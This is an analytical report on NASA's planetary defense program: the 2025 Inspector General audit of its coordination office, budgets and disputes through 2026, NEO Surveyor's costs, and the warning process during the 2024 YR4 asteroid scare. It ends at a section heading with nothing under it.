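NASA issued its first *Planetary Defense Strategy and Action Plan* in April 2023. The plan has eight goals, two of which concern NASA's own organization and communications, and 42 actions. It divides responsibility among eleven parts of the agency, including its lawyers, its budget office and the Administrator's office. The PDCO leads the effort, so a handful of people had to track all 42 actions, including some assigned to offices they had no authority over.

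### What the auditors found in 2025

The NASA Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in June 2024 and published its findings a year later. The auditors interviewed officials in eight parts of NASA headquarters, at JPL, at the Minor Planet Center and at two observatories. They read NASA's plans and budgets and outside research. They compared NASA's 2023 plan with seven practices that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommends for agencies that must work together. These include naming the people responsible and measuring results.

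The method suited an examination of NASA's internal management, but it was weaker on how the PDCO works with the rest of the government. The auditors listed interviews with staff from only one other federal agency, FEMA. They also relied on their professional judgement to decide how well NASA had followed each practice.

According to NASA officials, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) had averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents since 2016, made up of seven or eight people who mostly worked part-time. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, one contractor who helped manage grants, and part-time staff equivalent to about three full-time employees. At the end of 2024, both the Planetary Defense Officer and the manager of the Near-Earth Object Observations Program were serving in an acting capacity.

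The auditors believed that the situation they had described in 2014 "largely remains". That is a little harsh, since Johnson had no staff at all in 2014. An average of 4.5 is also within the four to six posts that he had called the minimum. But he made that estimate for an office that mainly awarded and supervised grants, and NASA had since added a deflection test, a space telescope, emergency exercises and much more work with other countries.

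The auditors also compared the PDCO with the three other offices in the Planetary Science Division, using budgets for fiscal year 2023.

| Office | Funding ($ million) | Structure | Current and future missions | Led by a senior executive | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Programs | 1,062.5 | Program | 12 | Yes | Exploratory science |
| Planetary Research | 310.6 | Program | 0 | No | Exploratory science |
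| Mars Exploration | 248.1 | Program | 9 | Not in March 2025, though the post has that rank | Exploratory science |
| PDCO | 135.5 | Hybrid | 1 | No | Applied science |

A senior executive here means a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career managers in the federal government. The PDCO is not unusual in lacking one, because only one of the four offices had such a leader in March 2025. The table does not give staff numbers for the other offices, so it cannot show whether NASA staffs planetary defense more thinly than the rest of the division.

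The PDCO does differ from the others in structure. The auditors call it a hybrid because it runs a research program and oversees space missions, yet it is not an official program office under NASA's rules. An official program has a written plan, fixed points at which managers decide whether to continue, and regular reviews by outsiders. The PDCO's informality lets a small team work flexibly with less paperwork, but it also deprives the office of the usual means of telling senior managers what it needs. The auditors suggested that the office write a program plan and pointed to an updated edition of a NASA rulebook that their predecessors had cited in 2014.

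Johnson's 2016 briefing suggests how this problem outlasted the first audit. It reports that NASA had officially established the NEO Observations Program as a research program and formalized its documents. NASA had therefore fixed the program that the auditors criticized, but then placed it inside a new office that had broader duties and no such structure.

### Two proposals that NASA did not act on

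NASA had known about these problems for at least two years. In its April 2023 plan, the agency promised an independent study of how it organized planetary defense, to help its leaders decide on changes. The Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy, a group of policy analysts at headquarters, drafted the study by July 2023. NASA never released it, because officials expected the Science Mission Directorate and the agency's leaders to object.

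The draft gave several reasons for the PDCO's troubles besides a shortage of staff. Until recently, scientists had not ranked planetary defense highly in their formal advice to NASA. Its missions competed for money with prominent projects such as the effort to bring rocks back from Mars. The directorate's culture favoured research questions over public services, and the PDCO lacked the standing of an official program.

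In September 2023, the PDCO itself proposed that NASA raise the rank of the Planetary Defense Officer and create two new posts, a deputy and an executive officer. It also wanted to share administrative work among more people, and to have one person handle relations with other federal agencies and another with foreign governments. The office said it had succeeded so far by stretching its staff across many tasks.

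PDCO officials discussed the proposal with the directorate's leaders in March 2024, but NASA had taken no action by January 2025. One official in the Planetary Science Division agreed that the officer's responsibilities deserved the higher rank, but other posts in the directorate were ahead in the queue for promotion. By then the division had new leaders, and the executive branch had stopped hiring. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office that had drafted the independent study.

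In this account, the division's managers broadly agreed with the PDCO but gave other things priority, and nobody rejected the proposals on their merits. The treatment of the independent study is more troubling. The study was meant to give NASA's leaders an outside view of the office, but officials withheld it because they expected those leaders to dislike it. The auditors recommended that NASA use the findings of its unpublished draft.

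### Goals that nobody could measure

The auditors found little or no way to track progress on four of the eight goals in NASA's 2023 plan. The four goals covered finding and studying asteroids, developing technology for missions, improving NASA's organization and improving its communications. Officials agreed that many of the goals were ambiguous, and they were unsure how to measure them. The problem with asteroid searches is surprising because Congress had given NASA a numerical target for them in 2005. NASA's own goal was broader and called only for better capabilities.

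Responsibility for the actions was also unclear. NASA had assigned them to offices, but not always to particular officials. Some offices did not know they had a role, and others did not know which of their staff was responsible. Officials in two offices thought NASA should change or swap the leading and supporting roles. Several actions began with "continue to" and described work the PDCO already did, so NASA could complete them without improving anything.

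Of the four tests of ownership, these findings mostly concern answerability inside NASA. Congress can ask the agency how many asteroids it has found, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether NASA has improved its organization, because the officials responsible for that goal do not know how to tell whether they have met it.

### An operational duty in a science directorate

Most of the Science Mission Directorate's work is exploratory. Scientists propose questions about planets or stars, and NASA chooses the missions that seem most likely to answer them. Planetary defense is more like weather forecasting. It has to continue whether or not it leads to discoveries, because the ten-thousandth asteroid in a catalogue may be of little scientific interest and still hit Earth.

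This difference puts planetary defense at a disadvantage when missions compete for money. The auditors cited the National Academies, which reached that conclusion in 2019. They also cited the Small Bodies Assessment Group, a forum through which asteroid and comet researchers advise NASA. The group attributed some of NEO Surveyor's difficulty in winning selection to scientists who did not see planetary defense as valuable. The group's members stand to gain from more asteroid funding, but the auditors also found papers that openly argued for spending scarce funds on exploratory research instead, so the evidence of bias does not come only from the group.

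The arrangement has also made long-term planning difficult. The PDCO told the auditors that it could not write a workable strategy without knowing how much money to expect, while the directorate's managers said they could not forecast its funding without a detailed strategy. Both concerns were reasonable, but the directorate was in a better position to end the deadlock, because it could have given the office a provisional figure to plan with or lent it someone to write the plan. The PDCO had drafted ten-year plans in September 2023 and a budget plan to 2030 in May 2024, but the auditors judged both too vague to act on.

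But staying in the directorate has considerable advantages. The Planetary Science Division has often supplied equipment that the PDCO did not have to build. In 2013 it reactivated a space telescope that had finished its work on stars and galaxies to look for asteroids. Renamed NEOWISE, the telescope discovered 215 near-Earth objects and measured more than 3,000 before NASA retired it in 2024. The OSIRIS-REx mission, which brought back samples from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, also provided knowledge useful for deflection, although the PDCO neither paid for nor managed the mission.

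The directorate also has the engineers and managers to run large space projects. An office with the equivalent of about four or five full-time staff could not build NEO Surveyor alone. If NASA moved the PDCO to the Administrator's office, it would have to either duplicate this expertise or leave the telescope with the directorate, where it would still compete for money.

The PDCO can rely less on borrowed missions than on its own. NASA planned to send the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft on to study the asteroid Apophis after its close pass by Earth in April 2029, but proposed cancelling the visit in its May 2025 budget request. The auditors estimated that an asteroid of this size comes so close about once in 7,500 years, which made the mission unusually important to planetary defense, but the PDCO had no control over it.

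Planetary defense has also gained standing among scientists. Every ten years the National Academies survey researchers and recommend priorities for planetary science, and NASA gives the recommendations great weight. The survey for 2023 to 2032 was the first to include planetary defense. An office outside the directorate would benefit less from this change. The directorate also runs other practical services, such as its space weather program, and the auditors thought the PDCO could learn from them.

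The auditors wanted NASA to give the office a proper structure within the Planetary Science Division and did not recommend moving it. The evidence supports them. Most of the problems they found came from too few staff, a low rank and the lack of a formal program, all of which NASA could fix without moving the office. The strongest argument for a move is that NASA failed to fix them for two years after its own staff had pointed them out. An officer who reported to the Administrator would at least not have had to wait behind other posts in a science directorate.

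### NASA's reply and the position in 2026

NASA answered the six recommendations in June 2025. It agreed with five and partly agreed with the sixth.

| Recommendation | NASA's reply | Promised date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep NEO Surveyor's funding stable, or promptly tell Congress if other missions must come first | Agreed, while maintaining a balanced range of science missions | 30 November 2026 |
| Plan with the National Science Foundation for the role of existing observatories once the new telescopes are working | Agreed, if money is available | 30 November 2026 |
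| Write a detailed strategy and a long-range roadmap | Agreed to write an internal roadmap | 31 March 2027 |
| Give the PDCO an appropriate structure | Agreed | 31 March 2026 |
| Add measures, progress tracking and resource forecasts to NASA's strategy | Agreed, once the new structure exists | 31 March 2026 |
| Check that NASA's antenna network can handle NEO Surveyor's data | Partly agreed | 31 March 2026 |

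NASA committed to little in several of these replies. It promised to work with the National Science Foundation only "to the extent practical". It also made the new measures depend on the new structure but set the same deadline for both, so any delay to the structure would delay the measures.

The disagreement over antennas was reasonable. NEO Surveyor can store about four days of observations and needs to send them to Earth roughly once a day. Demand for NASA's antennas sometimes exceeds supply by as much as 40 percent, and the project's managers feared that crewed flights would take priority. NASA agreed to review the arrangements, but it expected missions to compete for antenna time and said that they already planned for interruptions.

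The auditors marked all six recommendations as resolved, which means only that they found NASA's plans acceptable. They close a recommendation after checking that NASA has done the work, and it is unclear whether they have closed any of the six.

The clearest changes since the audit concern the PDCO's staff and rank, the subject of the fourth recommendation. NASA's 2024 staff biography *Josh Handal* listed Handal as a program analyst. By March 2026, NASA listed him as the PDCO's executive officer. The office had asked for such a post in 2023, but retitling an existing employee does not add to the staff.

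In the spring of 2026 NASA also looked for a permanent Planetary Defense Officer. The vacancy notice, *Planetary Defense Officer*, offered a salary of $197,201 to $210,811 and listed advising the head of the Science Mission Directorate among the duties. The job was in the Senior Executive Service, which would give the office the senior leadership it had lacked in the auditors' comparison. That would be the most important improvement in the office's standing since 2016, although the officer would still work within the Planetary Science Division.

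Kelly Fast, who had managed the NEO Observations Program, became acting head of the PDCO in mid-2024, and Brent Barbee probably replaced her as permanent head in August 2026. NASA still listed Fast as acting officer in the middle of that month. About a week later, the team list in *Julie Ziffer*, a NASA staff biography, named Barbee as Planetary Defense Officer, without the word "acting". *Planetary Protector* (2026), a profile of Fast in the University of Maryland's Terp Magazine, still called her the acting officer on 4 September, but magazines prepare such profiles well in advance, and NASA's own list is the better guide to who works there.

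## How planetary defense has been funded

NASA planned to spend $296.7 million on planetary defense in fiscal year 2024, more than seven times as much as ten years earlier. About 86 percent of that was for one telescope, NEO Surveyor. The head of the PDCO does not set the office's budget, and to get the 2024 money the office needed the agreement of its division, its directorate, the White House and Congress.

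### Who decides the money

The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. NASA starts work on a budget long before the fiscal year begins. The PDCO drafts a plan, and the Planetary Science Division weighs it against Mars rovers, probes to the outer planets and research grants. The Science Mission Directorate divides its own total between planetary science and other fields, such as astronomy and the study of Earth.

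NASA negotiates its proposed budget with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's annual budget request. The request is only a proposal. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill, and both chambers have to pass the same text before the President can sign it.

An appropriation act usually sets a total for NASA's science work. The appropriations committees specify amounts for particular missions in a statement that accompanies the bill, and NASA allocates the rest in an operating plan, which it can revise during the year. Planetary defense can therefore have three different figures for the same year: what the White House requested, what Congress provided and what NASA finally planned to spend.

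A small program can lose funding at any of these stages, but the choices made inside NASA are the hardest for outsiders to see. In 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the PDCO's long-term funding plans depended on how much the division could spare and on winning support inside and outside the directorate. The office had reported in a 2014 audit that NASA had spent about $100 million on near-Earth objects since 1998, from its budget for planetary science research.

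### The budget since 2002

The figures below are in millions of dollars, with no adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Total | NEO Surveyor | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | Annual budget | 4 a year | – | 4 a year |
| 2011–2012 | Annual budget | about 20 a year | – | about 20 a year |
| 2013 | Annual budget | 20.5 | – | 20.5 |
| 2014 | Annual budget | 40 | – | 40 |
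| 2016 | First budget of the PDCO | 50 | – | 50 |
| 2023 | Final operating plan | 135.5 | 90 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | Final operating plan | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2026 | White House request | 304.2 | 266.3 | 38.0 |
| 2027 | Projection | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 |
| 2028 | Projection | 81.0 | 37.1 | 44.0 |
| 2029 | Projection | 84.1 | 33.1 | 51.0 |
| 2030 | Projection | 74.0 | 33.0 | 41.0 |

The figures up to 2014 come from the Inspector General's first audit, and the 2016 figure comes from Lindley Johnson's briefing on the new office. The second audit gives the 2023 total and the telescope's $90 million, and the last column for that year is the difference between them. Before 2016, the last column includes money the search program paid for some early work on NEOCam, the proposal that became NEO Surveyor. In 2009 the program received a further $1.9 million from another NASA research budget.

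The figures from 2024 onward come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*, published in May 2025. The 2024 column shows NASA's operating plan as last revised in September 2024. The 2025 column shows what Congress enacted, but only for NASA's main accounts, so it is blank for planetary defense. The 2026 column shows the White House's request, and the four later columns are nonbinding projections. The estimate of about $300 million a year in the mid-2020s is therefore based on one operating plan and one request. For 2025, the Inspector General gives $41 million for the NEO Observations Program alone.

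Planetary defense received 1.2 percent of NASA's $24.9 billion budget in 2024. Excluding the NEO Surveyor telescope, the share was less than 0.2 percent. The White House's 2026 request would have raised planetary defense's total share to 1.6 percent, mainly by cutting NASA's overall budget by about a quarter. The share would fall to 0.4 percent by 2028, with the telescope built.

### What caused each rise

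The search budget rose fivefold between 2009 and 2011, and the auditors don't explain why. NASA's interest in sending astronauts to an asteroid probably helped, since a crew would need a suitable asteroid with a well-known orbit. NASA was already considering asteroids as destinations before President Obama announced the plan in April 2010, which was too late to shape the fiscal year 2011 request the White House had published that February. The National Research Council probably also helped by pointing out in 2009 that nobody had paid for the 140-metre survey.

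The doubling to $40 million in 2014 is more clearly connected with astronauts. In April 2013 the White House proposed the larger search budget together with the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would capture an asteroid weighing up to 1,000 tons and move it into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would take samples. NASA first had to find an asteroid small enough to move, and its search program was the obvious way to find one. The proposal came two months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, which made a bigger search easier to defend in Congress.

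NASA dropped the capture mission in 2017, but funding for searches and related research stayed at about $40 million a year or a little more. The plan for astronauts thus had a lasting benefit for planetary defense, which had never been its main purpose.

Most of the early money went to existing work. In 2013 the ten largest awards made up 67 percent of the search budget. They included $1.1 million for JPL's NEO Program Office and $1.2 million for LINEAR, the survey that had led the search around 2000. The NASA Office of Inspector General criticized NASA for awarding LINEAR $6.5 million over five years even though its ability to detect asteroids had already declined steeply. NASA also bought larger cameras, better data systems and more time on the Pan-STARRS telescope and the Arecibo radar. It spent only about $1 million a year studying how to deflect asteroids or limit the damage.

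Spending on spacecraft accounts for the growth after 2016. The PDCO paid for DART, which NASA launched in November 2021, and then for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Between 2023 and 2024, the total budget rose by $161 million while NEO Surveyor's rose by $166 million, so spending on everything else fell slightly.

### The budgets that experts proposed in 2010

In *Defending Planet Earth*, the National Research Council described what the United States could do at three levels of annual spending. With $10 million, it could continue the existing searches, keep the two planetary radars working and pay for a modest amount of research, but it would never complete the 140-metre survey. With $50 million, it could also support a large ground-based telescope and possibly complete the survey, though that sum alone would not pay for a space mission. With $250 million, it could search from both the ground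 and space and test a way of deflecting an asteroid. The council expected the country to need the highest level for less than a decade.

In the same year, the NASA Advisory Council's task force proposed spending $250 million to $300 million a year. This was close to the National Research Council's highest funding level and more than ten times what NASA was about to spend.

NASA's planetary defense budget was below the council's lowest level in 2009. It reached the middle level in 2016, but in 2023 it was only about halfway to the highest. It passed that highest level, $250 million, in 2024, fourteen years after the two reports. But American consumer prices had risen by a little over 40 percent in that time, so the council's $250 million was worth about $360 million in 2024 money. That is more than NASA planned to spend in 2024 or expected to spend in any later year up to 2030.

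Still, NASA has done or begun much of what the council hoped the largest budget would pay for. DART tested deflection, and the space telescope, NEO Surveyor, is under construction. NASA took on these projects largely one after the other, so the smaller budgets mainly delayed the work. The council thought that with quick funding NASA could finish the survey as early as 2022, but NEO Surveyor's targets imply a finish in about 2040.

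### Did the office change the trend?

Spending grew more slowly in percentage terms after NASA opened the PDCO in January 2016 than before. The search budget increased tenfold between 2009 and 2014, or about 58 percent a year. Planetary defense spending increased almost sixfold from 2016 to 2024, or about 25 percent a year. If the PDCO had attracted more money, growth should have been faster after it opened.

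This comparison is a little unfair to the office, because growth from $4 million looks dramatic when the starting point is so low. In dollars, the later increase was far larger, at $247 million against $36 million. But essentially all of that later increase went to NEO Surveyor. Spending on everything else was $40 million in 2014 and $41 million in 2024. Prices rose by about a third over those ten years, so the money for ground telescopes, orbit calculation and research lost nearly a quarter of its value. Over the same period, the office also became responsible for emergency exercises and international work.

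The case for the office therefore depends on how much it helped to get the space telescope funded. Scientists had proposed the telescope before the office existed, and the 2005 goal and outside pressure also helped. But the office gave NASA a budget in which public safety alone could justify a mission, whereas NEOCam had to compete as a science mission.

The office probably made it easier to fund DART and NEO Surveyor, but it didn't raise the budget for routine work. Congress's numerical goal seems to have helped NEO Surveyor more than the office did, because the goal would have given NASA a reason to build the telescope however the agency was organized.

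### NEO Surveyor's selection, cost and schedule

NEOCam's team completed a detailed concept study in August 2016 as a finalist in NASA's Discovery program, a competition for relatively inexpensive planetary missions. In January 2017 NASA chose two other spacecraft, Lucy and Psyche, and gave NEOCam money only for further study. Both winners were also asteroid missions, but their targets were distant asteroids that scientists wanted to study to learn about the early solar system.

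The project had its first formulation review in 2018. In 2019 the National Academies recommended an infrared space telescope in *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes*, which also described how planetary defense is at a disadvantage when it competes with science missions. In 2020 NASA reworked NEOCam into NEO Surveyor.

The telescope no longer had to compete for selection, but it still needed money every year. In fiscal year 2021 NASA gave the project less than it had requested, and the schedule lengthened. In 2023 the project received $90 million, although NASA had projected that it would need $174.2 million. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives the estimates from before and after this second shortfall.

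| Date of estimate | Development ($ million) | Total cost, including operations ($ million) | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 639.7 | 896–991 | February to June 2026 |
| November 2022 | 1,361.5 | 1,595.1 | No later than June 2028 |

The project's total cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch moved back by about two years. Spending less in one year can make a spacecraft more expensive because engineers stay on the payroll for longer and contractors renegotiate their prices. Short of money, the team kept working on the telescope's riskiest parts and postponed work on the spacecraft that would carry it. JPL, which manages the project, then had to renegotiate contracts with the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah and the aerospace company BAE Systems. The new terms added $136 million.

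Unstable funding, which the auditors blame for the growth in cost, clearly did harm but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The shortfall in 2023 was $84 million, while the estimated total rose by at least $600 million. The renegotiated contracts account for roughly a fifth of that rise. The 2021 estimate also dates from the start of preliminary design, when engineers know much less about what they will have to build. NASA made no formal cost commitment to Congress until November 2022, so some of the increase probably reflects better estimates.

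Money remained tight after NASA set the new budget. In 2023, as part of a deal on the national debt, Congress set two-year caps on most discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget it decides every year. NASA gave the project no cost reserves, which pay for unforeseen problems such as a part that fails in testing, until fiscal year 2025. By March 2025, covering the project's known risks would have taken more than all of its reserves. NASA planned to bring forward reserve money from later years, leaving less for the final stages of the work.

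The technical work was going better. The project passed its critical design review in February 2025, which cleared it for assembly and testing. NASA had already hired SpaceX to launch the telescope for about $100 million. The Eaton wildfire in southern California had affected several JPL engineers in January, and the telescope team was behind schedule, but the auditors still expected the project to meet its cost and launch commitments.

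The launch deadline is still June 2028. NASA projects that the telescope's budget will drop from $305.5 million in fiscal year 2027 to $37.1 million in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, about nine months before the deadline. NASA therefore expects to have paid for nearly all the construction by that October, and fixing a serious problem late in testing would require money that is not in the projections.

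### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by 24 percent and its science budget by 47 percent. Planetary defense was one of the few parts of NASA science that the request did not cut. It would have received $304.2 million, slightly more than in 2024, while the Planetary Science Division as a whole would have received 32 percent less. Planetary defense's share of the division's budget would have grown from 11 to 16 percent.

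Congress rejected the general cut. Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that the House passed a bill by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. Kiraly works for the Planetary Society, which had campaigned against the cuts. The bill, which became law, gave NASA $24.4 billion, including $7.25 billion for science. Congress also made the bill's detailed accompanying statement legally binding, so NASA could not treat the amounts for particular missions as advisory.

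Congress had some reason to insist on this. A staff report by House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuses NASA of following the President's 2026 budget request during 2025 instead of the laws Congress had passed, which NASA's leaders had denied doing. The report is partisan, and none of its three case studies concerns planetary defense. But if the accusation is right, even an appropriation protects a program less than the law suggests.

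The White House made almost the same proposal again on 3 April 2026. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $18.8 billion for NASA, a cut of 23 percent, with $3.9 billion for science and $1.9 billion for planetary science. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026), the Planetary Society's head of space policy, counts 53 science missions that would probably end. Dreier also notes that the request continues to fund three missions close to launch, including the asteroid telescope NEO Surveyor.

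It was hard to tell how individual programs would fare because the White House left the previous year's actual spending out of the budget request and NASA had not yet said how it would spend its 2026 money. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 22 April, explains that members could not compare smaller parts of the budget with earlier years. The best guide to NEO Surveyor's expected needs in 2027 is NASA's previous projection of $305.5 million.

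The House Appropriations Committee allotted the telescope at least $283.7 million, about $22 million less than that projection. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, reports that the committee intended the money to keep the launch on schedule. The committee kept NASA's total at $24.4 billion and planetary science at $2.5 billion, close to their 2026 levels, but cut science overall by 17 percent. It also included $20 million for the spacecraft that NASA had planned to send to the asteroid Apophis, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The year before, the White House had proposed cancelling that visit.

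Congress did not finish the bill before the fiscal year began. On 1 September, the House approved a temporary measure, which the Senate had already passed, to keep the government open until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such measures normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending, which can be awkward for a project that needs more money each year as launch approaches.

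Most recently, on 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own proposal, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026) puts NASA's total about half a billion dollars above the House figure. Senators could still amend the draft, and the two chambers had yet to agree on a final bill. Neither the White House nor the House committee had tried to stop NEO Surveyor, so the dispute was more likely to delay the mission than to end it.

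### Is the spending enough?

People who think spending is too low can point to the missed 2020 deadline, which the NASA Office of Inspector General blames on inadequate funding. They can also point to NEO Surveyor, because underfunding delayed the telescope and made it more expensive.

The auditors also worry about funding after NEO Surveyor launches. They expect the spacecraft and the Rubin Observatory to increase the number of near-Earth objects found about tenfold. Other telescopes will have to observe many of these objects again to refine their orbits and measure their properties. Yet NASA projects a budget of only $41 million to $51 million a year from 2028 to 2030 for all planetary defense work except NEO Surveyor, and that budget must also cover maintenance of old telescopes and research on deflection.

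Under the same projections, NASA could not fund a new planetary defense spacecraft after NEO Surveyor. The National Academies have recommended practising a rapid flyby of an asteroid, because in an emergency governments would want a close look at it before deciding how to deflect it. Other possibilities the auditors mention are a series of NASA missions launched every two years and more deflection tests. DART tried only one method on one small asteroid, and asteroids differ greatly in size and structure.

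The case that spending is adequate is that NASA found nearly all the asteroids over 1 kilometre on a very small budget, which removed most of the expected deaths. Each further million dollars reduces the risk by less, and it comes largely from a planetary science budget that also funds other missions with a strong claim to the money.

Defenders of current spending can also say that the projected fall in 2028 looks worse than it is. The total planetary defense budget drops by $265 million that year because NASA will have finished building a telescope, while the budget for everything else rises by about $3 million. This is less reassuring about new missions, because NASA needs several years to design a spacecraft and would have to start spending on the next one soon.

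The PDCO might also struggle to spend $100 million more a year sensibly. The auditors found that it had too few staff and no detailed long-term plan, and the LINEAR award suggests that NASA did not always direct its earlier money to the most productive telescopes. Some of the extra money could pay for staff and planning, so these problems are a reason to increase the budget gradually.

A rough calculation helps test the two positions. The National Research Council estimated 91 deaths a year. At the $1.6 million per life that NASA's 2003 team used, that implies an average loss of about $146 million a year worldwide. If NEO Surveyor prevented half of that loss, it would take about 22 years to repay its $1.6 billion cost. At the American value of about $7 million per life, it would take 5 years. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the estimate of deaths dates from 2010 and the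 calculation leaves out property damage, the cost of deflecting whatever the telescope finds, and any special weight for the survival of civilization. The telescope still looks worthwhile, but by a much narrower margin than the cheap searches before it.

Opinion polls offer some support for spending more. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that six in ten Americans consider monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA. The finding shows that the work is popular, but not how much people would pay for it or which other missions they would give up.

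NASA's current planned spending on NEO Surveyor seems about right, although the money came years late. The budget for everything else is harder to justify, because its value has fallen since 2014 and the work it pays for is about to grow. Raising it by half would cost about $20 million a year, less than 0.1% of NASA's 2024 budget.

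## Who would warn of an impact and who would stop one

NASA pays for most of the American impact warning system from the part of its planetary defense budget that does not go to NEO Surveyor. That system had its most serious test in January 2025, when astronomers calculated that an asteroid about 60 metres wide had a more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Within three days, the United Nations had told its member states. The danger disappeared in February as astronomers measured the orbit more precisely. At the time, no government had a spacecraft ready to send to the asteroid if the danger had persisted.

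### From a telescope to the White House

A survey telescope photographs the same part of the sky several times a night, and software looks for points of light that move against the stars. The observatory sends the positions of any unknown object to the Minor Planet Center, which posts them on a public page so that other astronomers can confirm the find. Once they do, the center gives the object a designation and publishes the measurements.

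Two computer systems at JPL then look for possible impacts. Scout analyzes unconfirmed objects, some of which may be only hours from Earth. Sentry projects the orbits of confirmed objects over the next century. ESA and a group in Italy run their own versions of Sentry, so each team can check the others' results.

Scout matters most for small objects found late. In June 2018 astronomers discovered 2018 LA, an asteroid a few metres wide, about eight hours before it exploded over Botswana. At first the possible impact points stretched from southern Africa across the Indian Ocean to New Guinea.

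If a threat looks credible, JPL alerts the PDCO. The rules for what follows are in NASA's *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017), an internal directive that carries out the White House letter of 2010. The Planetary Defense Officer decides whether the threat justifies a formal notice. The NASA Administrator informs the White House, and other officials inform the rest of the government in a fixed order:

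1. the National Security Council
2. OSTP
3. the military's national command center
4. U.S. Strategic Command
5. the State Department
6. the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, if the impact would affect the United States
7. U.S. Northern Command

NASA tells Congress after the White House has acknowledged the notice, and the PDCO tells the public.

Under the directive, the officer must consider the object's size and either its chance of impact or the distance of its pass, but there is no numerical trigger. The usual trigger, a chance of impact above 1 percent for an object larger than 10 metres, comes from criteria that an international group of space agencies adopted in 2017. NASA treats this trigger as the point at which it must notify others.

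That group is the Space Missions Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which is chaired by ESA and advises on missions to deflect an asteroid. The PDCO coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and analysts that issues impact warnings. The United Nations endorsed both in 2013, but membership is voluntary and neither can give orders to a government. IAWN sends its warnings to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes them to member states.

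In the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021), an interagency working group confirmed that NASA does not need White House approval before it warns other agencies. This removed one possible source of delay, which could matter a great deal if astronomers found an object only hours before impact. The directive needs attention because its published text gives an expiry date of January 2022, though NASA was still following it three years later.

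### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Most of what follows comes from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025). Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on loan to the PDCO, wrote it at the request of Kelly Fast, then the acting Planetary Defense Officer, and her predecessor, Lindley Johnson. An office that orders a review of its own work is unlikely to get a harsh one, but Borzych interviewed 36 specialists, drew on about 900 emails, and recorded several missed opportunities.

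| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | An ATLAS telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
| 31 December | – | JPL alerts the PDCO |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | European estimates are close to 1% |
| 27 January | just over 1% | All three teams agree that the threshold has been crossed |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notifies the White House, FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department |
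| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN office and SMPAG |
| 30 January | – | The UN office notifies member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 20 February | under 1% | New observations point to a miss |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and IAWN send the all-clear |

The percentages given here are JPL's where the teams' estimates differed. At the peak, ESA put the chance of impact at 2.8 percent and the Italian group put it at 2.3 percent.

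Astronomers rate impact threats on the Torino Scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of impact with the likely damage. Two or three new asteroids reach level 1 each year. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on 27 January 2025, the first to do so since Apophis in 2004.

Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) says that observations had made 2024 YR4 the most dangerous space rock ever discovered. It was the most dangerous only in its probability of impact. Apophis, whose probability peaked at 2.7 percent, reached level 4 on the Torino scale. It is about 335 metres wide and, at the same speed and density, would release more than 170 times as much energy as 2024 YR4.

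### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Early observations showed the path of 2024 YR4 around the Sun quite well, but left much more doubt about how far along that path it would be on 22 December 2032. Its possible positions on that day formed a long, thin line that passed through Earth. The chance of impact was roughly the share of the line that Earth covered.

In calculating the chance of an impact, Earth counts as wider than its diameter because its gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise miss. JPL calculated that 2024 YR4 would approach at 13 kilometres per second and hit at 17, which gives an effective width of 12,742 × 17/13, or about 16,700 kilometres. If the asteroid's possible positions were spread evenly along a line, that line would be about 1.7 million kilometres long for a 1 percent chance of impact and about 540,000 kilometres long for a 3.1 percent chance.

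Each good observation shortened the line of the asteroid's possible positions. While Earth was still on the line, it took up a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rose. Once the line no longer included Earth, the probability fell almost to zero within days. Analysts had expected this pattern. In January Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit at JPL, told Fast that the chance would probably reach 1 percent. His director thought it might reach 4 or 5 percent and hoped it would then drop to zero.

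The rise was still informative, because astronomers had ruled out only positions in which the asteroid would miss Earth. But even at the peak, a miss was about thirty times as likely as a hit.

### What the episode revealed

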